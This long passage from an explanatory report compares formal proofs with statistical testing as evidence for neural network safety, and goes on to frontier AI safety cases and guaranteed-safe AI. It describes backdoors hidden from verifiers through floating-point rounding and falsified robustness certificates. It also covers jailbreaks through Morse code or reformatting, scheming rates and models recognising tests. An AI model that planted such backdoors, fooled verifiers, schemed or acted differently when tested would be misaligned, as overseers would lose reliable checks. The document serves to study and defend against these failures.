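| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, in 4 h 35 min |

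ProVe_SLR ran on a recent computer with a graphics processor, while Boetius and colleagues used a ten-year-old desktop without one. Whether the bounds are tight enough depends on the target. If a safety case required a violation rate below 2%, network 4,3 would pass after ten minutes, when its upper limit was 1.92%. Network 5,8 violates the target, but its lower limit was still 1.97% after an hour of computing, which is too low to prove the violation.

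Some properties are much harder to bound. After an hour, the lower and upper limits were 0 and 30.45% for one network on property 7, and 0 and 15.23% for another on property 8. These limits are correct but too wide to be very informative.

Marzari and colleagues' second algorithm, CountingProVe, combines proof with randomness. It samples some violations and cuts the input region so that about half of them lie on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count. Each violation has a one in two chance of being kept at each cut, so after three cuts the algorithm multiplies its count by eight. If the remaining region then contains 10% of all inputs and 2% of those are violations, the algorithm estimates that 8 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 1.6% of all inputs are violations.

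A single estimate can be far too high or too low, but the average over all random choices is correct however badly the cuts divide the violations. CountingProVe reduces each estimate slightly and takes the lowest of 350 as its lower limit. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this limit is too high is below 0.8%. The algorithm gets an upper limit by doing the same with safe inputs. Marzari and colleagues claim at least 99% confidence for the interval, but their argument guarantees only about 98.4% because either limit can be wrong.

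All three methods have produced figures for the five ACAS Xu networks on which Exact Count ran out of time:

| ACAS Xu network | RoMA, 10 to 15 min | CountingProVe, about 4 h | Branch and bound, 1 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,1 | 0.82% | 0.45% to 5.01% | 0.17% to 2.07% |
| 2,3 | 1.76% | 1.23% to 4.21% | 1.00% to 2.68% |
| 2,4 | 1.04% | 0.74% to 3.43% | 0.04% to 2.06% |
| 2,5 | 1.91% | 1.67% to 4.10% | 0.35% to 3.13% |
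| 2,7 | 2.79% | 2.35% to 5.22% | 1.27% to 4.31% |

RoMA's estimates all lie inside both intervals. This is better evidence for RoMA than the original study had, because it covers the networks that study could not check. It shows that RoMA's estimates are wrong by at most about 1.6 percentage points, which is still a wide margin for rates of 1% to 3%. For every network, CountingProVe gives the higher lower limit and branch and bound gives the lower upper limit, so an engineer could combine these two limits into a narrower range.

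Results for other ACAS Xu networks show how a sampling method can miss rare violations. According to Marzari and colleagues, property 2 fails for 34 of the 36 networks, so at most two satisfy it. But when Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe, a method whose upper limit has a stated confidence of 99.9%, it gave a limit of 0.00% for four networks. At least two of these must contain violations, which are either rare enough to round to 0.00% or missing from the samples. Branch and bound did not find them in a minute either, but its upper limits of 0.54% to 1.37% allowed for them.

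### Why the undecided part shrinks slowly

The undecided regions lie along the boundary between safe and violating inputs. With five inputs, this boundary has four dimensions, so halving the width of the boxes that cover it roughly halves the undecided share but takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes. For network 5,8, the share fell from 1.55% to 0.59% when the computing time rose from a minute to an hour. Reducing it to one in a billion would take more than 22 further halvings, each with about 16 times as many boxes as the last, which no computer could manage.

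A network with no violations has no boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. If it also meets the specification with some margin, the software can eventually prove every region safe, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls to zero. Proof can therefore support a one-in-a-billion claim by ruling out failures altogether, but it is much less useful for showing that a network fails about once in a billion inputs.

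Adding inputs makes the problem worse, because with nine inputs, each halving takes about 256 times as many boxes. Adding neurons may matter less. Boetius and colleagues tested networks of 10 to 10,000 neurons that predict income from four facts about a person, and the computing time hardly changed. They warn, however, that the larger networks may not have had more complicated boundaries.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of regions by placing the cuts better. Their software samples each undecided region, keeps mostly the samples whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fits a decision tree to them. The tree's cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, leaving large regions on either side that Li and colleagues call probabilistic hulls. Because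 CROWN must then prove each hull safe or unsafe, a poor sample can waste time but cannot make the resulting bounds wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the resulting intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. An older tool, ProbStar, gave intervals 4.6 to 12.0 points wide. The new method gave a better upper limit on the failure probability, which is the limit a safety case usually needs, for all nine networks. ProbStar gave a better lower limit for eight. Simple branch and bound timed out after two hours on every network. But Li and colleagues ran it until each undecided region had a probability below 1 in 100,000, and they always cut the longest side, whereas Boetius and colleagues used a different rule for their results. The two studies' violation rates are not comparable either, because Li and colleagues used normally distributed inputs and counted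 an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" had the lowest score.

They also tested rocket-landing controllers, which have nine inputs. The four intervals were 8 to 65 points wide. The widest would allow almost any conclusion about the controller's safety, although it was narrower than ProbStar's.

All these limits depend on the probabilities engineers assign to the inputs. Boetius and colleagues checked whether a network that predicts high salaries treats men and women similarly enough to meet a fairness rule. The network passed under a distribution that gave some probability to negative ages. When they restricted the inputs to realistic values, the software proved that the same network broke the rule.

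### Conformal prediction for reachable sets

NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can also compute reachable sets by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outputs to construct a set with a guaranteed probability of containing the next output. Its developers say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this option works better for large networks and inputs, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

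In its basic form, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a centre for the set and a way of measuring distance from it, using one sample of outputs.
2. They draw m new inputs at random, run the network and measure how far each output is from the centre.
3. They sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the radius of the set.

If the next input comes from the same distribution, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 distances. The next output therefore lies inside the set with probability at least k/(m + 1). With 999 samples and the 990th distance, this lower bound is 99%. The result does not assume a normal distribution or require any knowledge of the network. A badly chosen centre or shape makes the set larger, but the guarantee still holds.

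The 99% is an average over all the samples that engineers might have drawn. A particular set may contain more or less, and in this example it has only about a 54% chance of containing at least 99% of future outputs. Engineers need a second probability to make a claim about the set they actually computed. Here they could say with 95% confidence that it contains at least 98.4% of outputs.

Taking the largest distance as the radius gives the strongest claim. The probability that the set misses a share p or more of future outputs is then at most (1 − p)ᵐ, the same formula as for m test runs without a failure. Conformal prediction therefore needs as many runs as ordinary testing to support a given failure probability, but it also gives engineers a set they can compare with several specifications.

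The network can produce outputs outside the set, so the set is not an over-approximation. A set that lies within the permitted limits bounds the probability of a violation but does not prove that the specification always holds. For the hangar drone, if the highest peak in 2,995 simulated flights were 9.0 m, this would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 flight in 1,000 goes above 9.0 m.

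## Assumptions that can void a proof or a test result

Suppose engineers prove that the hangar drone never rises above 9.8 m, and a colleague flies it 2,995 times without a failure. The drone can still hit the beams at 10 m if the proof describes a slightly different drone, or if the weather changes after the last test flight. Every proof assumes that its model matches the real system, and every test result assumes that later conditions match those of the test. Researchers have found cases in which these assumptions are false.

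### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. For example, 64-bit numbers hold about 16 digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ gives 10¹⁷ again. As a result, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0, but the same sum reordered as 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1.

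In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used this effect to hide a backdoor, which is a behaviour that an attacker can trigger. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and added a few neurons, one of which computes this sum. If the top left pixel has more than 5% of full brightness, the deployed network gets 1, which switches the backdoor on and raises the answer by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The verifier, MIPVerify, used optimisation software that added the numbers in another order and got 0, so it treated the backdoor as permanently off. MIPVerify reported that small pixel changes could produce a wrong answer for 4.38% of the test images, exactly as for the original network, when the true figure was 100%.

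Ordinary networks have the problem too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two image classifiers without tampering with them. They darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter the label, then searched for such a change by adjusting the pixels by tiny random amounts. Across 64 images and five standard ways of computing the same network, they found a counterexample in 82 of 320 cases. One fast method for graphics processors produced counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases, and the most reliable method produced them in 8.

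Looser bounds gave some accidental protection, which a tighter verifier would lose. CROWN, the linear relaxation method, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for cases this close.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that loose bounds are not enough when an attacker chooses the weights. Murray attacked a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code other researchers had formally verified. The certifier uses a constant L that limits how fast the gap between the winning score and any other score can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is larger than L × ε, no input within a distance ε of the original should change the label.

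Murray added about a million to every neuron in each network's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this would change almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, it made the rounding errors roughly a million times larger. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but some of their certificates became false.

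| Altered network | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 204 | 2.5% |
| Colour photographs | 370 | 7.9% |

The search may have missed others. On the unaltered networks, the same search found no false certificates at the usual values of ε, and a different search found them only for changes of about two millionths or less. So rounding is unlikely to matter for an ordinary network on ordinary inputs, but a safety case can't rely on that if an attacker could supply the network or choose its inputs.

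A verifier that rounds its bounds outward can still exclude the value a deployed network computes if the two add numbers in different orders. A presentation by Continental (2026), the car parts manufacturer, gives the example of computing 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Adding the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 1s together first gives the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that adds the 1s first gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2, which excludes the 2⁵³ computed by a network that adds them one at a time.

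Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and *TAO* (2025) notes that results can vary with how a system schedules its work. An attacker could therefore build a network that behaves well on the assessor's computer and badly on the customer's. Continental reports a verifier that accounts for different orders of addition and can bound such backdoors, but had not published the work as of February 2026.

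### A pendulum that passes or fails

A proof about a machine also depends on the equations that describe the machine. In the 2026 competition for reachability tools, a neural network controller has to swing a pendulum towards the upright position. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second. Its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second.

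In the benchmark, the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that this system meets the specification. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that in that model, a run from the highest starting angle and speed is still outside the permitted range after half a second.

The two verdicts do not contradict each other, because they concern different systems. The controller fails when it reacts faster. This may be because delay often weakens a controller's damping, which could make the pendulum swing back slightly sooner when the controller acts on old readings, but the competition report does not investigate the cause. The model with fixed intervals is closer to a real digital controller, but the benchmark leaves out the time a real one needs to compute each torque.

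The benchmark also sets friction to zero and gravity to 1. If the units are metric, that is about a tenth of gravity on Earth. However tight its bounds are, the proof does not apply to a real pendulum of the same size. Simulated tests that use the same equations have the same weakness, but a test on a real pendulum does not.

### Harms the specification leaves out

A system can meet its specification and still cause the harm engineers wanted to prevent. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, they used properties written by the engineers who had designed the software. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one such property, which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network that always advised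 turning towards the other aircraft would satisfy this property.

Such properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a series of advice and on how the aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee has to include the aircraft's motion. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) took this approach and found a case in which the system's advice causes a near mid-air collision. An aircraft has already cleared the path of a much faster one coming up from behind. When the two are about ten miles apart, the system advises the slower aircraft to make a weak right turn, which eventually takes it back into the faster one's path.

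Robustness has a similar gap because it does not require correct labels, so a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

Engineers can also make mistakes when they encode a specification for a verifier. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness requirement that fits on one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard format. Users must also negate the requirement by hand, because the tools search for violations. The format has no formally defined meaning, so nobody can prove that a tool reads it correctly.

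Testing has these problems too, because a test checks only what the specification covers. If engineers record only the hangar drone's altitude, a flight that stays below 10 m but hits a worker counts as a pass.

### Conditions that change after testing

The 2,995 flights without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 only for the mix of conditions in which they took place. The failure probability is the total frequency of all the situations that cause a failure, so if no situation becomes more than k times as common, the probability rises by at most a factor of k. Suppose a drone fails in a kind of gust that occurs once in 10,000 flights. On a coast where that gust is 100 times as common, the drone will fail once in 100 flights.

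Testing sets no such limit for situations that never occurred in the tests. Suppose all the tests were in dry weather, but 1% of later flights take place in freezing rain. In the worst case, the drone fails on all of those flights, which raises the upper limit on its failure probability from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Another million dry flights could not bring that limit below 1%.

A proof that covers every wind speed up to 12 m/s holds regardless of how often each speed occurs, but it doesn't cover a wind of 13 m/s. For many networks, the permitted range is hard to state. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so specifications often cover only small regions around the training examples.

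### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately rather than drawing them from the operating distribution. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, random users may never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Levy and Perl accept this limit for their proposed statistical certificate, which covers a network's own errors but not deliberate attacks.

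Ordinary test accuracy reveals little about such inputs, as the backdoor in the digit network shows. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly both before and after Zombori and colleagues inserted the backdoor, because the backdoor stays inactive when the top left pixel is black, as it is in every test image. Testing on more images with a black top left pixel would not have exposed the backdoor.

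Testing the network on randomly changed images would have exposed this backdoor. If an engineer picks the top left pixel's brightness at random between 0 and 10%, it exceeds the 5% trigger level half the time. This test runs the network's actual code, so the verifier's rounding error doesn't affect it. But if an attacker required 30 particular pixels to exceed the level at once, only about one random image in a billion would trigger the backdoor.

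Rare conditions can have the same effect without an attacker. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle certain unlikely winds. Only verification revealed the problem.

### Many answers to a few requests

Language models can respond differently to the same request if a user changes its formatting. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) gave 160 harmful requests to 11 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each request in 20 versions with small changes such as capital letters or punctuation. For most models, the best and worst safety scores across the versions differed by at least 5 percentage points. The largest difference was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B. Levy and Perl cite the study's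 figure as how often leading models switch between refusing and complying (5 to 20 percent), which is slightly different from the gap in safety scores that the study measured.

These differences are between whole test scores, so they don't measure how often a single request changes from refused to answered. That rate could be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the score. Chance can also produce large differences. If a model refused each request at random with 90% probability, the best and worst of 20 scores would typically differ by about nine points. The comparisons between pairs of versions are better evidence. Stanovsky and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in a median of 24% of pairs, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce.

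The experiment produced 35,200 answers, or 3,200 per model, from only 160 requests, each written in 20 versions. The answers may therefore not be independent. If a model had refused every time, treating its answers as independent would give an upper limit of 0.09% on its failure probability under the rule for clean runs. But if all 20 versions of a request always got the same response, the model would have passed only 160 independent tests, and the limit would be 1.9%.

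Most cases lie in between. For n answers with m answers per request, a standard formula for the effective number of independent answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,200 answers are worth about 305. Asking each request another 20 times would raise this only to about 312, while 160 new requests would double it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case its test results can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

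### What closes the gaps

Tighter bounds and longer test series reduce the errors that engineers already measure. They close almost none of these gaps.

| Gap | What it weakens | Would a tighter bound or more runs close it? | What can close or narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Proofs | No | Bounds that include rounding; whole-number arithmetic |
| Bug in the verifier | Proofs | No | Proof checking |
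| Wrong system model | Proofs and simulations | No | Independent models; tests on the real system |
| Missing harm | Proofs and tests | No | Wider specification; incident reports |
| Changed conditions | Tests, and proofs outside their stated range | No | Monitoring with a safe fallback |
| Adversary | Tests | No | Proof for all permitted inputs |
| Dependent runs | Tests | Only if the new runs are independent | New requests, days or places |
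| Sensitivity to wording | Tests | Only with new wordings | Wordings taken from real use |

**Proof checking** protects against bugs in the verifier. Verifiers are large programs, but some can output a proof that a much smaller program checks step by step, so an assessor only has to trust the smaller program. This does not help if the proof describes a system that differs from the real one. The certifier that Murray attacked had a computer-checked proof that it was correct, but the proof assumed that the network used exact arithmetic.

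Murray fixed this problem by changing the theorem. His certifier also calculates how much rounding can change the network's scores, and it certifies an image only if the gap between scores exceeds L × ε by enough to cover that error. For example, suppose the gap is 0.70 and L × ε is 0.60, so the old check passes the image. If rounding can change the gap by up to 0.06 at each of the two inputs the check compares, the new check requires a gap of more than 0.60 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.72 and rejects the image.

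The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found. It still certified nearly as many images on every network except the one for colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its allowance was so large.

Murray developed the proofs with AI tools, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them, so it doesn't matter who wrote the individual steps. A person still has to read the definitions, the assumptions and the final theorem, as Murray did. Separate Python code issues the certificates, and nobody has verified it, so a bug there could produce a false certificate.

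Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by restricting a network's numbers to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is large enough compared with any possible rounding error, the software can round each result back to the exact value, and every computer gets the same answer.

**Monitoring** addresses changed conditions. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects when a system leaves the conditions its certificate covers, then starts a safe fallback. The hangar drone, for example, could carry a wind gauge that makes it land when the wind is stronger than the proof covers. This works only if the drone can land before the wind lifts it into the beams, and the gauge does not protect it against freezing rain.

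Monitoring can also reveal that an assumed frequency is wrong. If dangerous gusts really came once in 10,000 flights, the chance of two or more in the first 100 flights would be only about 1 in 20,000. An engineer who saw two should stop relying on the old test results, even if the drone survived both.

**Independent models** can expose an unquestioned modelling choice. The pendulum is an accidental example, because immrax's different model showed that the verdict depends on the controller's timing. If two teams model a system separately and reach opposite verdicts, they can look for the cause in the differences between their models. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both teams may have made the same mistake, as teams writing separate versions of a program often do.

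## The two kinds of evidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. Some of their developers now write safety cases, or documents that closely resemble them, but they have less to work with than the hangar drone's engineers. A large language model is a known formula, but it is far too big for current tools to prove useful bounds on its outputs. There is also no specification of when an answer about biology is dangerous that is as clear as the drone's "stay below 10 m".

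The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj and colleagues drew up after a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, finds weaknesses in both kinds of evidence. Formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier models behave. Tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". For example, people discovered only after one model's release that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code.

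### How developers argue that a model is safe

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) review the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published several safety case templates. One is for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and another is for arguing that outside controls would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies.

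Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that most of these arguments start too late. The developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test how engines cope with bird strikes, but their argument for safety also covers decisions made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

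In the worked example, the top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events fall under this claim: the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different aims. For each event, the developer gives evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. For the weapons event, the developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. A named person must then accept this risk or pay for more protection.

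This makes the reasoning easier to check, but tests would still provide most of the evidence for the individual steps. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its instructions, from over 10% to under 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 cases in a million similar tasks, and the figure applies only if the test scenarios resemble real use. Feakins and colleagues expect little help from formal methods, which engineers have long struggled to apply even to simpler software.

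Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form as a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, consists of eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and an assessment of the finished models. Each of the four is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

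Several weak judgements can add up to a strong one if they would be wrong for different reasons. But if models recognised tests and behaved well in them, the assessment of the finished model and the experience with its predecessors could both be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Separately written programs have a similar weakness when they fail on the same inputs.

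### Inability arguments and precautionary safeguards

An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it cannot do what a particular harm would require. Since nobody can measure the model's true capability exactly, the developer deliberately estimates it too high. Testers might switch off the safety filters, use expert prompts, and replace the dangerous task with an easier one, such as planning an experiment instead of carrying it out. If c is the true capability, ĉ the high estimate and T the level at which the model becomes dangerous, the argument is

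c ≤ ĉ < T.

This argument has the same form as the proof that a drone stays below its limit because an over-approximation of its reachable set stays below that limit. If ĉ is above T, the result is inconclusive, and a cautious developer treats the model as dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of protections, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it had been able to rule it out for earlier models. The protections included classifiers that screen conversations for help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

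It is still unclear whether this was a false alarm. Anthropic later said that Opus 4 was "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, the radio station WDBO reported, but the threshold in 2025 concerned people with basic training.

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) judges that the model has reached CB-1, the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has not reached CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

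At CB-1, the safeguards are therefore no longer a precaution against a capability that the model might not have. The company still has to decide how much they should block:

- In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described safeguards that sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.
- In August, the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports.
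- In September, it chose what it called a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity, because the new model was better at hacking.

Anthropic also offers the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A biologist whose legitimate requests Fable blocks can therefore get help without Anthropic loosening the safeguards for everyone.

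### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A developer could instead measure directly how much a model helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

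The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

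| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The 95% interval for the first ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6. Only the last difference in the table was statistically significant, and that comparison excludes 25 people who missed too many sessions.

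The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. The AI models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

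The test measured the right behaviour but had too few successes to measure it precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for planning such trials, a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

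A safety case could cite the upper end of the interval. If the developer's threshold were a tripling of novices' success rate, the trial would support the claim that these models fell below it. That claim would cover the average effect on people like the participants over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more skilful users could all increase the effect. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

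The result came too late to guide the decision about Opus 4. Anthropic released that model in May 2025, the trial began in June, and the researchers published in February 2026. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a trial like this each time, so it has to rely on faster and less realistic tests.

Those tests can give a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code about biology on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A developer who used such tasks in an inability argument would have got a far higher estimate than the laboratory trial gave, and a cautious estimate should be higher. But a developer who had chosen only one of the benchmarks, a long-form virology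 test, would have seen no benefit from AI, because novices scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without it.

### A safety margin is not a bound

The choice of benchmark matters because the first half of the inability argument, c ≤ ĉ, is unproven. For the drone, the software constructs a set guaranteed to contain every state that the model of the drone can reach. For a language model, testing shows only that the true capability is at least as high as what testers managed to elicit. The developer then adds a margin for what the testers may have missed. This is like taking the highest test flight, 9.0 m, adding half a metre and calling 9.5 m a guaranteed bound. If the true maximum is 10.3 m, the drone can still hit the beams.

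The margin could be too small if a user finds a better prompt or connects the model to new tools, or if the model performs below its ability when it recognises a test. More testing may uncover such gaps, but no calculation gives the size of the remaining ones. Methods that extrapolate from the worst tested queries, like that of Jones and colleagues, assume that untested queries follow the same trend.

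A cautious estimate may also have to be raised over time, whereas a proved bound remains valid. If an engineer proves that a drone stays below 9.8 m and a second method gives 11.5 m, the first bound still holds for the same model of the drone. Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was not an upper limit, and the company raised it from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

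The threshold T is uncertain too. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with that judgement but objects that the company does not say what result would have changed it.

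In one of the exercises behind the judgement, teams used the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model.

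Opinions of that kind are weak evidence. In the novice trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Mowshowitz thinks this modest improvement probably did not cross the threshold, but doubts the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Even a large enough margin protects people only if the safeguards it triggers are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. An assessor who checked only the capability estimate, or only how well the classifiers performed in tests, would have missed this.

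### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace such judgements with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out an approach with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

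For the hangar drone, the world model would be the equations of flight with winds up to 12 m/s, and the specification would be the 10 m limit. An AI of any size could propose a flight plan, and the drone would follow it only if the verifier proved it safe, so nobody would have to analyse the AI itself. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm, as safety targets for jet engines and nuclear reactors often are.

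The case for this approach is that tests can miss dangers because a highly capable system may find actions that no tester thought of, and an adversary may look for them on purpose. A proof covers these actions if the world model includes them. The *Singapore Consensus* lists related lines of research, including turning what a network has learned into verified code and building systems from smaller verified parts.

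Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Proving that an AI will not help cause an epidemic would require a world model that describes pathogens, human bodies and societies in detail, and accurate data on their current state, which nobody can collect. Dickson therefore expects guarantees only about rough approximations of the world over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist at Anthropic, raised similar doubts in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

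Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to both critics in January 2025. She argued that a world model need not be exact, because it can allow for a range of possibilities where knowledge is incomplete. She added that developers can start with narrow uses instead of trying to prove that a general-purpose chatbot is harmless, and that every other way of arguing for safety also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones.

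The reply is convincing for systems such as power grids or aircraft, where engineers know the physics and can state the limits, but less so for the harms that frontier developers worry about most. A world model that allowed for everything biologists do not know about a new pathogen would have to include some very bad outcomes for almost any laboratory work. The verifier would then reject harmless experiments along with dangerous ones, the same kind of false alarm that a loose bound causes. Narrowing the range of possibilities would raise Dickson's objection again, because someone would have to justify the exclusions.

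### Proofs about small networks and ordinary software

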